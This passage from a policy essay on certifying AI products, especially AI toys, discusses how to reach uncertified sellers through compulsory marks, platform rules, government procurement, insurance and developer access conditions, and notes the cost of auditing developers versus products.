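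The sellers who most need checking may never apply to a voluntary scheme. If buyers assume that an unlabelled product is average, as Pfeuffer's participants did, the cheapest sellers can keep their customers without forging a label.

### Ways to reach sellers who do not apply

The simplest response to sellers who skip certification is to make it compulsory, as the EU has done for high-risk AI. This also gives bad sellers a stronger reason to get or fake the mark, since they cannot sell legally without it. The toy inspections show what can happen when the mark is compulsory, self-assessment is the norm and few authorities check.

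App stores, online shops and cloud platforms could refuse products without a certificate. Walmart already has such a rule for AI toys. Platforms can act against foreign sellers that courts cannot reach, by removing their listings or withholding their money. A platform would have to check each certificate with the assessor instead of accepting a document from the seller. It would also need a reason to be strict, such as the liability the EU plans to impose on marketplaces for products they fail to check.

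Governments can also use their power as buyers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest rules for health and defence. A ministry can make a contract conditional on seeing the evidence behind a certificate. But if officials only check that a supplier has a certificate, suppliers will look for a fast, cheap one, as the market for SOC 2 reports suggests.

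Insurers have a better motive than most assessors to judge safety accurately, because they lose money when a product they have judged safe causes harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. They also want public contracts to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for those risks. An insurer would then charge a careless developer more, or demand an audit before providing cover.

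This works only for harms that lead to claims. If a toy frightens a child or leaks recordings and the parents never find out, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to ask about that risk. Many small sellers have no insurance, but a platform could require proof of cover before listing them, so that an insurer's money would be at risk even if the seller had none.

### A few large developers and thousands of small sellers

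Certification is much more likely to work for large developers than for the firms that build on their models. The leading developers are few and well known, have assets a court can seize, and sell to businesses that read contracts. An assessor can return to them after every major release. The small sellers are numerous and often hard to identify, and many sell to people who look only briefly at the product page.

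Concentrating on the developers would also be far cheaper. Suppose five developers supply the models for 5,000 products. Level 2 audits of all five would cost about $5 million, or $1,000 per product. A level 1 audit of each product would cost at least $1.5 billion.

A safe model does not guarantee a safe product, because the seller writes the system prompt, chooses the filters and decides where to store the data. Bondu exposed children's chats through its own web portal, which no audit of a language model would have covered. The Kumma bear gave dangerous answers while running on a model from one of the best-known developers. A toy maker that truthfully advertised a certified model could still mislead parents about the toy.

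The AI Act addresses part of this gap. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over responsibility for the conformity assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the original firm must hand over documentation, describe known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not use its system for high-risk purposes. Companies that supply a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will provide, and authorities can now fine them if they don't. These duties should make assessment easier for a small firm that wants to comply.

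Developers could do more by making certification a condition of access to their models. They could require makers of children's toys to get an outside test, check that the test covers the prompt and filters in use, and cut off those that do not comply. Developers know which accounts send requests and can block one in minutes, much faster than a market surveillance authority could trace a seller. OpenAI's action against the Kumma bear's maker shows that this is possible. But developers earn money from each request, so they have the same conflict of interest as a marketplace that earns a commission.

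Sellers who dislike such conditions can switch to a freely downloadable model and run it on their own servers. Even if the AI Act requires a written agreement, the model's developer may not know that the seller exists, and there is no seller account for it to close. The seller would still need a shop to sell through and a company to process its payments.
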